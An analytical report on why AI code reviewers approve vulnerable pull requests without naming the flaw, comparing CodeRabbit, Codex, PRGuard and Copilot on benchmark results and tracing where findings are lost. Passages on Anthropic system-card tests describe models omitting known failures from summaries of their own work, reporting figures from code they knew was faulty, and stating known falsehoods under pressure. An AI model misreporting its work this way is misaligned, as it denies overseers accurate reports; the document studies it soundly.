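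Navidrome, a music server, is the only project whose change Codex approved both times. The real fix protected four places in the code. Chen and colleagues left one unprotected by omitting a check that blocks non-administrators. Neither review mentioned the missing check.

The four approvals come from only three changes. Even with a true mention rate of 71%, a reviewer would have a 2.5% chance of mentioning none of three flaws. Chen and colleagues also picked the seven changes deliberately, to test whether free access to a repository is enough to find such flaws, and they treat the result as qualitative evidence.

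The change to n8n, a program for automating workflows, was hard for every reviewer in the study. Neither version of PRGuard blocked it, and neither CodeRabbit nor Codex named its flaw.

### CodeRabbit's seven non-blocking reviews

CodeRabbit reviewed 31 vulnerable changes. Of these, 19 were incomplete fixes for flaws, and the other 12 contained the new flaws that PRGuard had discovered. CodeRabbit blocked 24 of the 31 changes and named the target vulnerability in 16. Sixteen of its blocks were attributable.

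Each attributable block contains a mention, so the 16 attributable blocks account for all 16 mentions, and the seven reviews that did not block contain none. The same reasoning applies to each group of changes.

| Changes | Blocked, named | Blocked, not named | Not blocked, named | Not blocked, not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete fixes (19) | 12 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| New flaws (12) | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
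| All 31 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

CodeRabbit let 23% of the vulnerable changes through without naming the flaw, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 10% to 41%. None of its non-blocking reviews mentioned the flaw, but the true mention rate could be as high as 41%, as in the earlier example of seven approvals.

None of CodeRabbit's non-blocking reviews mentioned the target flaw, partly because of how the researchers assigned verdicts. They counted any actionable security finding rated Critical or Major as a block, so a non-blocking review could mention the target only if CodeRabbit rated it as less serious and reported no other serious security problem. That never happened in these 31 reviews. We can infer little from this about whether CodeRabbit would warn people in a project that lets it approve changes with Major findings. In such a project, some of the 16 reviews that named the flaw could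 have approved the change while still reporting the flaw.

CodeRabbit might not have approved all seven changes in a live project, where its default settings are stricter and also hold up approval for minor findings. But Chen and colleagues checked the comments in all seven reviews and found no mention of the flaw, and changing the threshold would not have added one.

CodeRabbit did much worse when the programmer had failed to add a check than when the flaw was in code that was present. Chen and colleagues group deleted checks with flaws in present code, because a reviewer can see the deletion in the diff. The invoice page would count as a failure to add a check, because its author never wrote the ownership check.

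| Type of flaw | Changes | Blocked | Named | Not blocked, not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code or a deleted check | 17 | 15 | 13 | 2 (12%) |
| A required check never added | 14 | 9 | 3 | 5 (36%) |

CodeRabbit's reviews revealed the flaw in only three of the 14 cases with a missing check. In another six, CodeRabbit blocked the change for a different reason.

CodeRabbit also named none of the seven flaws that a reviewer could prove only with code outside the changed files, though it named 16 of the other 24. Four of those seven are among the 12 new flaws. Chen and colleagues rated those four between 6.4 and 8.5 on CVSS, a ten-point severity scale, so the flaws CodeRabbit missed were not all trivial.

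These results probably don't mean that CodeRabbit is unusually weak. In *Evaluating AI Code Review Tools*, Lewis (2026) ranked it first among five tools he tested on bug-introducing pull requests from six open-source projects. This is only modest support, because the study covered bugs in general and was a partnership between Signal65, where Lewis works, and another organisation. CodeQL did far worse than CodeRabbit, finding none of the target vulnerabilities in the 21 changes its rules applied to. Its only blocking finding was about something else, so it would have let the other 20 changes through without reporting their target vulnerabilities.

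### PRGuard on the same changes

The version of PRGuard that runs on a DeepSeek model blocked 22 of the 31 changes and named 22 flaws, but the changes it blocked were not exactly those whose flaws it named. Twenty reviews named the flaw with the necessary evidence, but only 19 were attributable blocks, so one review named and proved the flaw without blocking the change.

This means at least one of the nine non-blocking reviews mentioned the flaw. At most three did, because the attributable blocks account for 19 of the 22 mentions. PRGuard with DeepSeek therefore named the flaw in one to three of the nine vulnerable changes it let through, and did not name it in six to eight. The corresponding figure for CodeRabbit is seven.

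Chen and colleagues emphasise that this version of PRGuard named 1.38 times as many flaws as CodeRabbit in the test, but this made little or no difference to how many flaws got through without a warning. Most of the additional mentions were in reviews that blocked the change, where a correct explanation helps the author fix the right problem.

The whole difference also comes from the 12 new flaws, of which PRGuard with DeepSeek named ten and CodeRabbit named four. Each named the flaw in 12 of the 19 incomplete fixes. CodeRabbit, the commercial product, did better on attributable blocks for those fixes, with 12 against nine for PRGuard with DeepSeek.

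The new flaws may favour PRGuard because another version of it selected them. Chen and colleagues say that these 12 cases are not an unselected comparison with CodeRabbit. The incomplete fixes are the fairer comparison, although the researchers collected them using the same procedure as for the cases they used to develop PRGuard.

On those 19 changes, PRGuard with GPT-5.5 blocked 13 and named the flaw in 14, so at least one of its six non-blocking reviews named the flaw. At most two did, because 12 of its blocks were attributable. It therefore let four or five changes through without naming the flaw. The DeepSeek version let through four to six this way, and CodeRabbit five. We can't tell from these results which of the three reviewers is least likely to let a flaw pass unmentioned.

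A change to Apache APISIX, which routes requests to web services, shows how PRGuard can name a flaw and still let it through. Both versions of PRGuard produced the right hypothesis about how the program handled a visitor's network address, but neither established that an attacker could reach the administrative interface. PRGuard comments without blocking when a flaw is suspected but unproven, so this was probably one of the non-blocking reviews that mentioned the flaw.

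### When the diff shows the deleted check

Chen and colleagues also tested both versions of PRGuard on the 44 changes made from real security fixes. Seven of these withhold a check, and the other 37 reverse one, so the diff shows its removal. The table combines the 44 changes with the 19 incomplete fixes. CodeRabbit did not review the 44 changes because of its rate limits and cost.

| Vulnerable changes | GPT-5.5: not blocked | Of these, named | DeepSeek: not blocked | Of these, named |
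|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete fixes (19) | 6 | 1–2 | 7 | 1–3 |
| One check withheld (7) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0–1 |
| One check reversed (37) | 11 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| All 63 | 20 | 12–13 | 14 | 5–8 |

The row for reversed checks has no range because both versions named all 37 flaws, so every non-blocking review in that row must have mentioned the flaw. For the withheld checks, the GPT-5.5 version named three flaws and had three attributable blocks, so none of its non-blocking reviews mentioned the flaw. The DeepSeek version also named three but had only two attributable blocks, so one of its non-blocking reviews could have mentioned the flaw.

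Across all 63 changes, GPT-5.5 mentioned the flaw in 60% to 65% of its non-blocking reviews and DeepSeek in 36% to 57%, both well above CodeRabbit's zero. Without the reversed checks, though, GPT-5.5 mentioned the flaw in only one or two of nine non-blocking reviews, and DeepSeek in one to four of ten.

This would make sense if visible deletions are easy to describe, since a reviewer that only summarises the diff will probably mention that a check was removed. Such deletions are rare in ordinary work, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to ordinary reviews, although they are based on only nine and ten reviews.

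The mentions of flaws in GPT-5.5's 11 non-blocking reviews were also weak. GPT-5.5 supplied the necessary evidence for 26 of the 37 reversed checks and blocked those same 26 changes, so none of the other 11 reviews contained that evidence. Some may have named the deleted check but dismissed its absence as harmless, which still earns credit for naming the flaw.

These reviews may not have been approvals either. PRGuard approves only when it has no findings left to report, so when it names a flaw without blocking, its verdict is almost certainly "Comment". If Chen and colleagues had counted approvals separately, PRGuard's mention rate among them would probably have been close to zero, even for the deleted checks, mainly because of the rule for choosing a verdict.

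The share of all vulnerable changes that passed without a mention is less sensitive to that rule.

| Reviewer | Test changes | Not blocked, not named | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | Incomplete fixes and new flaws (31) | 7 | 23% |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek | The same 31 | 6–8 | 19–26% |
| PRGuard with GPT-5.5 | Incomplete fixes and withheld checks (26) | 7–8 | 27–31% |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek | The same 26 | 6–9 | 23–35% |
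| PRGuard with GPT-5.5 | All 63, including reversed checks | 7–8 | 11–13% |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek | The same 63 | 6–9 | 10–14% |

Adding the reversed checks to the test leaves the number of unnamed flaws unchanged but cuts their share by more than half. A tester could lower the share further just by adding more deletions. The choice of changes therefore matters at least as much as the choice of reviewer when comparing figures from different tests.

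PRGuard would also look better if it blocked or warned indiscriminately. The GPT-5.5 version blocked five of 50 benign controls and the DeepSeek version blocked four, which suggests that PRGuard is not indiscriminate in general. The GPT-5.5 version did worse on the withheld checks, where it blocked four of the seven vulnerable changes and two of their seven repaired counterparts. CodeRabbit blocked none of six controls, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of wrongful blocks as high as 46%.

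All of these figures come from one review of each change. When Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard again on the 44 changes made from fixes, the DeepSeek version did worse than in the first run, which supplied the main results. It named 37 flaws, down from 40, and gave the necessary evidence for 29, down from 36.

Chen and colleagues built both PRGuard and the benchmark, which gives them an interest in the result. They reduced the risk of favouritism by freezing the grading rules and hiding the reviewers' identities from the judge models, but they still chose which kinds of flaw to include. An independent team could check whether that choice affected the result by assembling its own set of changes and running the same reviewers on it.

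### GitHub Copilot in early 2025

Amro and Alalfi tested the February 2025 preview of GitHub's Copilot reviewer. They submitted deliberately vulnerable code as pull requests in GitHub repositories set to request a Copilot review automatically, and compared Copilot's comments with the known flaws in each dataset. They gave Copilot no special instructions except in some repeat reviews.

| Code under review | Files reviewed | Comments | Subject of the comments |
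|---|---|---|---|
| Allsafe, mobile apps | 117 of 123 | 4 | Possible crashes and other faults |
| WebGoat, a web application for security training | 1,011 of 1,019 | 1 | A typing error |
| Cross-site scripting test case | 6 of 9 | 0 | – |
| SQL injection test case | 4 of 9 | 2 | Spelling |
| Wireshark | 878 of 898 | 0 | – |
| Insecure cookie test case | 7 of 11 | 2 | Spelling |
| dvws-node, a web service | 46 of 50 | 0 | – |

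In total, Copilot reviewed 2,069 of 2,119 files and made nine comments, none of which named a known vulnerability. Some of the test cases were small, with a standard flaw in a handful of files, so the size of the change can't explain why Copilot missed those flaws.

Results changed somewhat when Amro and Alalfi resubmitted some of the code with small changes that did not affect its behavior, this time asking Copilot directly to review it. On dvws-node, Copilot went from no comments to seven. A few concerned password fields or the cleaning of user input, but none explicitly named a vulnerability. A loose matching rule might have counted those few as security warnings, but they would not count as mentions of a flaw.

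Copilot's code reviewer missed some flaws because it did not support every type of file. It skipped the file in which the Allsafe app declares its permissions. When Amro and Alalfi asked Copilot's chat feature to review the same file, it found vulnerabilities.

The study couldn't measure how often a reviewer mentions flaws in code it approves, because Copilot could not approve pull requests at the time and left only non-blocking reviews. The researchers also didn't count the flaws in each project or choose one as the target. Most real pull requests have far fewer than 1,019 files, and a reviewer might do better on a short diff.

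The researchers list different datasets in their method and their results. They describe WebGoat as written mostly in C#, yet they report a review of its 174 Java files. They also announce a comparison with CodeQL, but their table of results has no CodeQL column. These inconsistencies would make the study hard to repeat exactly, but they don't cast much doubt on the main finding, because nine comments on more than 2,000 files of deliberately vulnerable code is very few.

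A new test is needed to know whether the finding holds for today's Copilot, because GitHub has changed the product since the preview. In September 2026, GitHub began letting administrators accept Copilot's approvals, so a failure to mention flaws now matters more than it did when Copilot could only comment.

### How much more newer models find

A reviewer can't report a flaw it hasn't found. Anthropic tested nine of its models on 21 known bugs in four widely used programs, including the database SQLite. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs by reviewing the source code, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

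Each bug made a program break a rule that its code was supposed to follow. The models received the unrepaired source code and had to submit an input that made it behave differently from the repaired version. This tests whether the bug is real more reliably than asking a judge model. But the researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning and did not grade an explanation, so the test doesn't show whether a model would have described the bug well enough for a maintainer to fix it.

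The conditions were also more generous than those of an ordinary review. Each model had three attempts at each bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per attempt, and needed only one success. The models examined existing code and did not decide whether to approve a change.

Some of the improvement may come from memory. Anthropic asked the models about the bugs without showing them any code, and Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs that had become public by the end of 2024. Nine of the 21 bugs were unfamiliar to every model. Mythos 5.2 found five of those nine and ten of the other 12. The gap suggests familiarity may have helped, though the two groups could also differ in difficulty. Even on the nine unfamiliar bugs, Mythos 5.2 did clearly better than Sonnet 4.5, which found none, and Opus 4.5, which found one.

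Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs when it had to work out the broken rule itself, and 20 when the researchers supplied the rule. Reviewers of real changes usually have to work out the rule themselves. If Mythos 5 had been reviewing changes that introduced these bugs, it would have left roughly half of them unreported, whatever verdict it gave and even if it reported everything it found.

### A test of whether models report known failures

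Anthropic has also measured how often its models leave out problems when they summarise their work. This differs from reviewing someone else's code for security flaws, but it is closer than a bug-finding test to the case of a reviewer that has the relevant information but does not report it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test in which the model receives the record of a coding session where something went wrong. Tests may have failed, a requested feature may be missing, or the coding assistant may have made a design decision without permission. The model must then summarise the work as if it had done it, without being asked whether there were any problems. It writes either a status report or a pull request description, which is often the first thing a reviewer reads.

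Claude Opus 4.8 failed to mention the important problem in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The card calls this a fivefold reduction, but the percentages differ by a factor of about 7.5. Either way, the large difference between two models from one company suggests that training can affect whether a model reports problems without being asked.

The 3.7% figure is not an estimate of how often Opus 4.8 would approve a security flaw without mentioning it. The failures in the test were already in the record the model had to summarise, whereas a reviewer must first discover that the invoice page lacks an ownership check. Anthropic also describes this group of tests as relatively simple and says the sessions were shorter than many in which the problem occurs in real use. Other models had produced the records, so Opus 4.8 was summarising work unlike its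 own.

A second test in the same card covers problems that a model notices but does not act on. The model must calculate results from data with a few faulty measurements, using code that mishandles them, for example by treating a broken measurement as zero. Models most often failed by noticing the questionable code but reporting the resulting numbers anyway. Opus 4.5 was especially prone to this, while Opus 4.8 never reported a false number.

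Neither test has its own section in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). The card describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has finished a task. But it also describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to say something it knows is false when it judges the harm to be low.

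## Why do flaws go unnamed in automated reviews?

Automated reviewers probably never recognised most of the flaws they leave unnamed. The evidence is thin, because few studies record the step at which a reviewer lost each flaw. Reviewers can also drop flaws after recognising them. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026), adding agents to filter out doubtful findings reduced the number of known flaws the system reported from 39 to 18 out of 50.

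An automated reviewer could fail to report the invoice flaw because it never read the relevant code, didn't recognise the flaw in it, or judged the flaw harmless. It could also discard a correct finding because of a filter or severity threshold, or leave it out when writing the review.

### The path through PRGuard

PRGuard is a useful system to follow because Chen and colleagues published each of its stages. Ordinary software first takes the changed functions and gathers related code, such as the functions that call them and other code that performs the same sensitive operation. For the invoice page, it might fetch a receipts page that does compare the owner with the visitor. A language model then describes what the change does, without proposing any flaw, and marks as unknown anything the code does not establish.

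PRGuard next looks for more evidence in two ways. It compares the description with 25 stored entries about how security flaws arise, which the researchers wrote using the 14 development cases. If an entry matches, PRGuard may fetch the kind of code that entry specifies, such as a page elsewhere that does a similar job. It also uses the changed code alone to list places to examine, so it can still examine them when the description matches the entries poorly.

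The model then proposes specific vulnerabilities, each with an attacker, a sequence of steps and a consequence. It omits any that the code contradicts. A separate run of the model tests the remaining candidates and gives each one a label:

- validated, if the code supports every step
- downgraded, if a necessary step remains unproven or the problem looks like an ordinary bug
- rejected, if the code contradicts the candidate or does not support it

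A fixed rule turns the labels into a verdict. PRGuard blocks the change if it has validated any candidate, comments if it has only downgraded ones, and otherwise approves. The model writes the review last and cannot add a vulnerability or alter the verdict.

PRGuard also limits how much code it handles. Its main scans cover only the first 24 changed files, and it keeps at most two callers of the changed functions. The model still receives the whole diff, but in a change to 30 files it would get less surrounding code for the last six. PRGuard records when these scans or its repository searches are incomplete. It does not record in each run whether it trimmed the collected code to fit the prompt, so trimming could hide a flaw from the model without any warning to investigators.

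### Missing checks and distant evidence

Chen and colleagues recorded where a reviewer would find the proof of each flaw: in the changed lines, elsewhere in the changed files, in another file linked by a call or an import, or in a file that does a similar job but has no direct link to the change. CodeRabbit named none of the seven flaws whose proof lay outside the changed files. If location made no difference, a gap this large between those flaws and the rest would arise by chance in only about 2 of 1,000 tests.

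However, six of those seven flaws were also missing checks, a kind of flaw that CodeRabbit seldom named anywhere. The table separates the two properties, using counts calculated from the published totals and case lists.

| Where the proof lies | Faulty code or deleted check: named | Check never added: named |
|---|---|---|
| In the changed files | 13 of 16 | 3 of 8 |
| Outside the changed files | 0 of 1 | 0 of 6 |

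When the proof was in the changed files, CodeRabbit named 81% of the flaws in faulty code or deleted checks but only 38% of the missing checks. Missing checks therefore seem harder to recognise, probably because a reviewer has to work out that a check should exist before noticing that it doesn't. For the invoice page, the reviewer might work this out from a similar page that has the check, or from a written rule.

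The separate effect of distance is less certain. Among missing checks alone, CodeRabbit named three of eight with nearby proof and none of six with distant proof, a difference that would arise by chance about 15% of the time. CodeRabbit also doesn't disclose which files it read, so it is unclear whether it never opened the files with the proof or read them and failed to connect the proof to the missing check.

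PRGuard with DeepSeek named nine of the 14 missing checks, and CodeRabbit named three. Each named 13 of the 17 other flaws. This suggests that PRGuard's search for comparable code helps specifically with missing checks. However, nine of the 14 missing checks come from the set of new flaws that another version of PRGuard had selected.

### What more code changes

Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard in four configurations on the 19 incomplete fixes to see how much the available evidence matters. In the table, "Proved" means the review named the flaw and supplied the necessary evidence.

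| What PRGuard had | GPT-5.5: named | GPT-5.5: proved | DeepSeek: named | DeepSeek: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diff only | 13 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Changed files, direct callers and callees, stored entries | 14 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| All collected code, no stored entries | 13 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| The complete system | 14 | 12 | 12 | 10 |

GPT-5.5 left five flaws unnamed, down from six, and DeepSeek left seven, down from nine. Differences this small could come from chance variation between runs. The number of flaws proved rose much more, doubling for GPT-5.5.

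PRGuard blocks a change only for a validated flaw, so proof affects the verdict. With just the diff, GPT-5.5 named 13 flaws but blocked nine changes, so at least four reviews named the flaw and still approved the change. The complete system blocked 13 changes. For GPT-5.5, the extra evidence mostly turned warnings into blocks and did little for the flaws it had not named.

Additional code was unlikely to improve naming much in these 19 changes, though, because a reviewer could prove 13 of the flaws from the changed lines alone. In VulContextBench, additional code helped GPT-5.5 identify far more flaws, but someone who already knew each flaw had chosen that code, so the model did not have to search for the code itself.

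Chen and colleagues also compared the diff-only and complete configurations on 12 missing checks. In the diff-only configuration, GPT-5.5 blocked one change, for a problem unrelated to the missing check, and DeepSeek blocked none. In the complete configuration, GPT-5.5 blocked that change and five others, and DeepSeek blocked five. These figures count verdicts, so they don't show how many more flaws the reviews named.

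None of these comparisons isolates the cause of the improvement. Between the diff-only and complete configurations, the researchers changed the amount of code, the division of the work into stages, the methods for fetching code and the use of stored entries. Comparing the two middle configurations doesn't isolate the cause either, because only one included the stored entries, and it had less code than the other. A cleaner test would give the model the same amount of code with and without the stored entries.

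### Searching the whole repository

The small test with OpenAI's Codex suggests that a reviewer can miss these flaws even when it is free to look wherever it likes. Chen and colleagues gave Codex a neutral prompt, with no hint that a change might be malicious or that similar code might be worth comparing. Across 26 reviews, including reviews of six harmless changes, Codex used its tools 12 to 47 times and read five to 23 files per review.

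In four of the seven vulnerable changes, the proof of the flaw was in unchanged parts of the changed files, and Codex named three of those flaws. In the other three, the proof was in similar code with no direct link to the change. Codex named none of these three flaws, although it blocked each change at least once.

The case of authentik, software that manages logins, shows why following links may not be enough. The change concerned one way of signing in, but the access check that would reveal the problem was in another, which none of the four changed files referred to. A reviewer would have to think of comparing the two. In Windmill, a workflow program, a reviewer would instead find too many places to compare. A search for its shared permission check returns 92, of which only eight are useful for comparison.

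PRGuard's search is designed for such comparisons, but these three cases provide little evidence that it works in general. The researchers used authentik to develop PRGuard. Both versions of PRGuard named the Windmill flaw, but that flaw was in the test because PRGuard had discovered it. Neither version blocked the third change, which was to n8n.

Codex missed the flaw in Navidrome even though the proof was in a file that the change had touched, so distance from the change can't explain this miss either. Codex may have overlooked that part of the file, or read it without realising that the administrator check was missing. The number of files it opened doesn't show which happened.

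Repository access looked more useful in OpenAI's own tests. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of GPT-5 on recent changes to popular open-source projects, with people grading the comments. Given only the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could also access the repository and run code. As in the PRGuard results, surrounding code helped the model separate real problems from false alarms. However, the test covered bugs in general and did not start from a known security flaw in each change.

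In a separate test on issues that people had already confirmed, Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer also caught fewer issues when it was allowed less time and computation. The number fell faster for code written by Codex than for code written by people.

### Flaws lost after the code has been read

Liu and Böhme come closest to tracing each missed flaw to the step where the review went wrong. Their system, CREED, uses a single prompt to make a language model first list what a function does, then infer what the developer must have assumed, and finally assess whether each assumption is reasonable and when it would fail.

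One of the CREED examples is almost the same as the invoice flaw. A function in PublicCMS, a program for managing websites, cancelled a payment after checking that it belonged to the right site and was still pending. CREED inferred the assumption that belonging to the site was sufficient authorisation, and classified it as unreasonable because another user of the same site could cancel a payment that wasn't theirs.

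The researchers tested CREED, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 functions, each with a recently disclosed vulnerability. CREED received credit for explaining 39 of the flaws. The researchers examined the other 11 by hand and found the first step that failed in each case.

| What went wrong | Flaws |
|---|---|
| CREED did not pick out the relevant operation in the code | 3 |
| It did not infer the relevant assumption | 1 |
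| It misjudged whether the assumption was reasonable | 1 |
| It did not find the condition that makes the assumption fail | 3 |
| It reached the right finding but left it out of the final report | 1 |
| It reported the flaw, but the judge model scored the report as a miss | 2 |

The two flaws in the bottom row were scored incorrectly, so CREED had reported 41 flaws and missed nine. It never reached a correct finding for eight of the nine, and it reached one for the other but didn't report it.

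The four failures in the third and fourth rows come closest to a reviewer wrongly judging a flaw harmless. In one missed case, a program let users share files they had no permission to download. Whether that is a flaw depends on the project's rules, so a reviewer with only general security knowledge could reasonably see nothing wrong. A misleading description of a change can also sway a reviewer's judgement.

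A commercial reviewer would probably omit a larger share of its correct findings from its final report than CREED did. CREED's prompt asked for every potential vulnerability, and it produced 310 findings for the 50 functions, so it was unlikely to leave many out. It also examined single functions and gave no verdicts, so its results are only a rough guide to how automated reviewers handle pull requests.

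### What happens when other agents filter the findings

Because few people would want to read 310 findings, Liu and Böhme also tried CREED inside VulTrial, an existing system in which one agent reports possible vulnerabilities and three others debate and filter them. This reduced the number of findings per known flaw from 7.9 to 2.8, which works out to a drop in the total from 310 to about 50. But the filter also cut the number of known flaws reported by more than half, from 39 to 18.

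Those totals don't show whether the other agents thought the 21 lost flaws were harmless, considered them unproven, or failed to carry them into the final report. Seeing only the function probably made the agents' task harder. When the researchers checked the first finding CREED had reported for each function, 13 of the 50 were false alarms. In ten of those, CREED had correctly described how something could go wrong, but code elsewhere prevented it. Agents that can't see that code have to guess whether such protection exists.

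PRGuard's filter can look further. While testing a candidate, it can request missing definitions in up to three rounds, with at most three per round and eight in total. It must request each one by name and cannot search freely. This helps when the invoice page calls a function whose contents PRGuard hasn't seen, but it would not help PRGuard find a similar page that the invoice code never mentions.

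The fixed rule that follows has three advantages. A doubtful flaw still produces a comment, so the author has a chance to resolve what PRGuard could not. The rule also has no severity threshold, so if PRGuard validates the invoice flaw but rates it minor, it still blocks the change. And because the model cannot choose the verdict, an investigator can trace every block or approval to the labels behind it.

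The rule mainly omits rejected candidates. PRGuard rejects a candidate if the code contradicts it, which is a good reason to leave it out. But it also rejects candidates that the code does not support, and a real flaw may lack support only because PRGuard did not fetch the right file. If it rejects every candidate, it approves the change, just as it does when it has found nothing to investigate. Sending the unsupported candidates to the author as comments would recover some real flaws but also produce more false warnings.

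Under this rule, a reviewer can also name a flaw and let it through, because a comment doesn't stop a merge. This explains why GPT-5.5 named every reversed check but did not block all of those changes.

### What commercial reviewers leave out by design

Some products discard certain kinds of finding even if they are correct. Anthropic's *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code* describes a command and a GitHub tool that look for problems such as SQL injection and faulty access control. The GitHub tool applies adjustable filters to reduce false alarms. Its default filter excludes:

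- denial of service, in which an attacker makes a system unavailable
- missing limits on how often someone can make requests
- exhaustion of memory or processing power
- generic complaints about input validation without a demonstrated effect
- open redirects, where a trusted link can send a visitor to a site of the attacker's choosing

Findings of these kinds are often, but not always, trivial. Two of the 12 new flaws in MalPR-Bench involve how a program that passes requests to language models enforces spending budgets. Chen and colleagues classify both partly as failures to limit resource use. A filter that excludes findings about resource exhaustion or request limits might remove them, depending on how the reviewer described the problem.

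Anthropic's separate Code Review product excludes less by default, but administrators can tell it to ignore certain folders or to report only severe, near-certain problems in them. They can also require it to cite a file and line number for every claim about what the code does. Anthropic says this rule reduces false positives. It may also reduce reports of missing checks, which have no line of their own, unless the reviewer cites the unprotected operation instead.

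Code Review can assign too low a severity to violations of a project's own rules. By default, it treats a new violation of the general instructions in a project's `CLAUDE.md` file as a Nit. If a team writes there that every database query must be limited to the current customer, the reviewer could classify the invoice flaw as a Nit unless it independently recognises the flaw as a serious bug. The team can avoid this by putting the rule in `REVIEW.md`, a file of instructions for reviews only, and stating that violations are Important.

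Claude Security, another Anthropic product, scans whole projects and uses a description of each project's risks. Anthropic invites teams to include the risks they have accepted, which are considered in choosing what to flag. A team could accept the invoice flaw during a staff-only trial and then forget to update the description when customers get access. The scanner might then not report the flaw, even though the team had accepted it only for the trial.

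Codex relies on its P0 and P1 threshold instead. The full scale runs from critical problems at P0 to suggestions at P3, according to *Codex CLI Automatic Code Review* (2026). If Codex finds the invoice flaw but rates it P2, the author won't see it on GitHub. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* explains that teams can change this with instructions in a file called `AGENTS.md`, even raising spelling mistakes to P1.

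The same file can help with flaws that Codex would otherwise not recognise, but only if someone has thought to write down the requirement they break. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, notes that reviewers easily miss important checks when only a few people know the context. *Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md* (2026), an independent blog post, reports secondhand that written rules raised the share of project-specific problems that OpenAI's reviewer caught from 58% to 98%. Anthropic similarly found that Claude Mythos 5 caught far more bugs when researchers told it which rule the code broke.

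### Why OpenAI prefers fewer false alarms

OpenAI deliberately accepted that its reviewer would miss some problems. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people stop using a tool that is slow or noisy, and that a tool nobody uses protects nobody. They want the reviewer to post findings for which this value is high:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching the invoice flaw would save 20 hours of work, checking the comment takes one hour, and the trust lost through a false alarm is equivalent to another three hours of work. A comment would then be worth posting if the reviewer estimated at least a 17% chance that it was correct. If catching the flaw would save only two hours, the threshold would be 80%.

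The formula therefore supports leaving out doubtful minor problems, but also reporting serious flaws when the reviewer is far from certain. It does not justify requiring high confidence for every finding. The reviewer also has to estimate severity correctly. If it mistook the invoice flaw for a two-hour problem and was 50% sure of it, following the formula would mean not reporting it.

Trębacz and colleagues report that they could use instructions to steer their models from posting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Such a reviewer would therefore have named some of the flaws it leaves out if its instructions had been different. They describe the loss from OpenAI's chosen setting as modest, but their assessment covers bugs of all kinds, so the loss for security flaws could be larger or smaller.

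### Findings that go missing in the final review

A limit on the number of comments can keep a flaw out of a review even if the reviewer considers it real and serious. CREED's results give an idea of the effect, because Liu and Böhme counted how many known flaws a person would find by reading only the first few findings for each function. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Findings read per function | Known flaws found |
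|---|---|
| First only | 23 of 50 |
| First two | 34 of 50 |
| First three | 36 of 50 |
| All | 39 of 50 |

A limit of three would have lost only three of the 39 flaws, while a limit of one would have lost 16. CREED did not rank its findings, so a product that puts the most serious ones first could lose fewer, provided it rates their severity correctly.

The summary can also hide a flaw. In an example configuration for Code Review, Anthropic suggests beginning the summary with "No blocking issues" if every finding is a Nit. If the reviewer had mistakenly rated the invoice flaw a Nit and found nothing more serious, the summary would begin with that false statement, and an author in a hurry might not read on to the comment describing the flaw.

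Sometimes a finding appears in the results but not beside the code. GitHub can reject an inline comment if the line has moved, for example because the author changed the code during the review. Code Review still lists the finding on a separate details page, so a tester who collected only inline comments would wrongly record that flaw as unreported.

Code Review can also fail or time out. It then posts no findings, and its status on the pull request is neutral, as it is after every completed review. The status title shows that the review failed, but a colleague who looks only for comments would see none and could assume the code was clean.

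## What do unreported approvals mean for people who oversee AI-reviewed code?

When an automated reviewer reports a security flaw in code it approves, a maintainer or security team can act as soon as someone reads the review. If the flaw goes unreported, they have to search for it in approved code that they have no reason to suspect, almost all of which is sound. This difference in effort matters when an organisation decides how far to rely on automated approval and how to check it.

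### What a mention makes possible

Suppose an automated reviewer approves the invoice page but writes that any logged-in user can open any invoice. A maintainer can overrule the approval. If only staff will use the page at first, the maintainer can instead merge it and assign someone to add the ownership check before customers get access. A tester can check whether the comment is right in a few minutes by logging in as one customer and requesting another customer's invoice.

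People don't always act on a warning, as the unresolved comments in OpenStack and Qt show. A written warning on a public project is also risky because attackers can read it. If the maintainers plan to merge the flawed code anyway, a private report to them is safer than a public comment. Anyone who counts unreported approvals then needs access to the private reports, or the count will be too high.

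### Review comments as a guide for fuzzing

A comment can help testers even if it is too vague to count as a mention. The evidence comes from fuzzing, a kind of automated testing in which a program called a fuzzer runs software on large numbers of generated inputs to find ones that make it crash. Most fuzzers keep an input and try variations of it if it reaches code that earlier inputs did not. They are less effective when a crash depends on an unusual value in code they have already reached.

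In *Following Dragons*, Luu, Pasdar and colleagues (2026) used code review comments to decide which values a fuzzer should explore. Working on PHP's source code, they looked for the function each security-related comment concerned and added an annotation there that made the fuzzer treat new values of a chosen variable as progress.

One of these comments came from a 2021 discussion of fibers, a PHP feature that lets a program pause and resume tasks. The reviewers were debating how to stop a fiber from overrunning its stack, the memory set aside for it, so the researchers annotated the variable that held the configured stack size. The fuzzer then found a malformed setting that passed PHP's checks and caused a stack overflow, which years of continuous fuzzing had not revealed. Nobody mentions malformed settings in the part of the discussion that the paper quotes, so the comment would not count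 as a mention of this bug, but it led the researchers to the right function.

In the main test, one researcher matched 37 of 117 security-related comments to functions. The team fuzzed each of the 34 versions of PHP that contained those functions for 24 hours. With the annotations, the fuzzer found 31 distinct crashes, compared with seven for a standard fuzzer on the original code. The paper describes this as "77% more bugs", but 31 is more than four times seven. The 77% appears to be the difference of 24 divided by 31.

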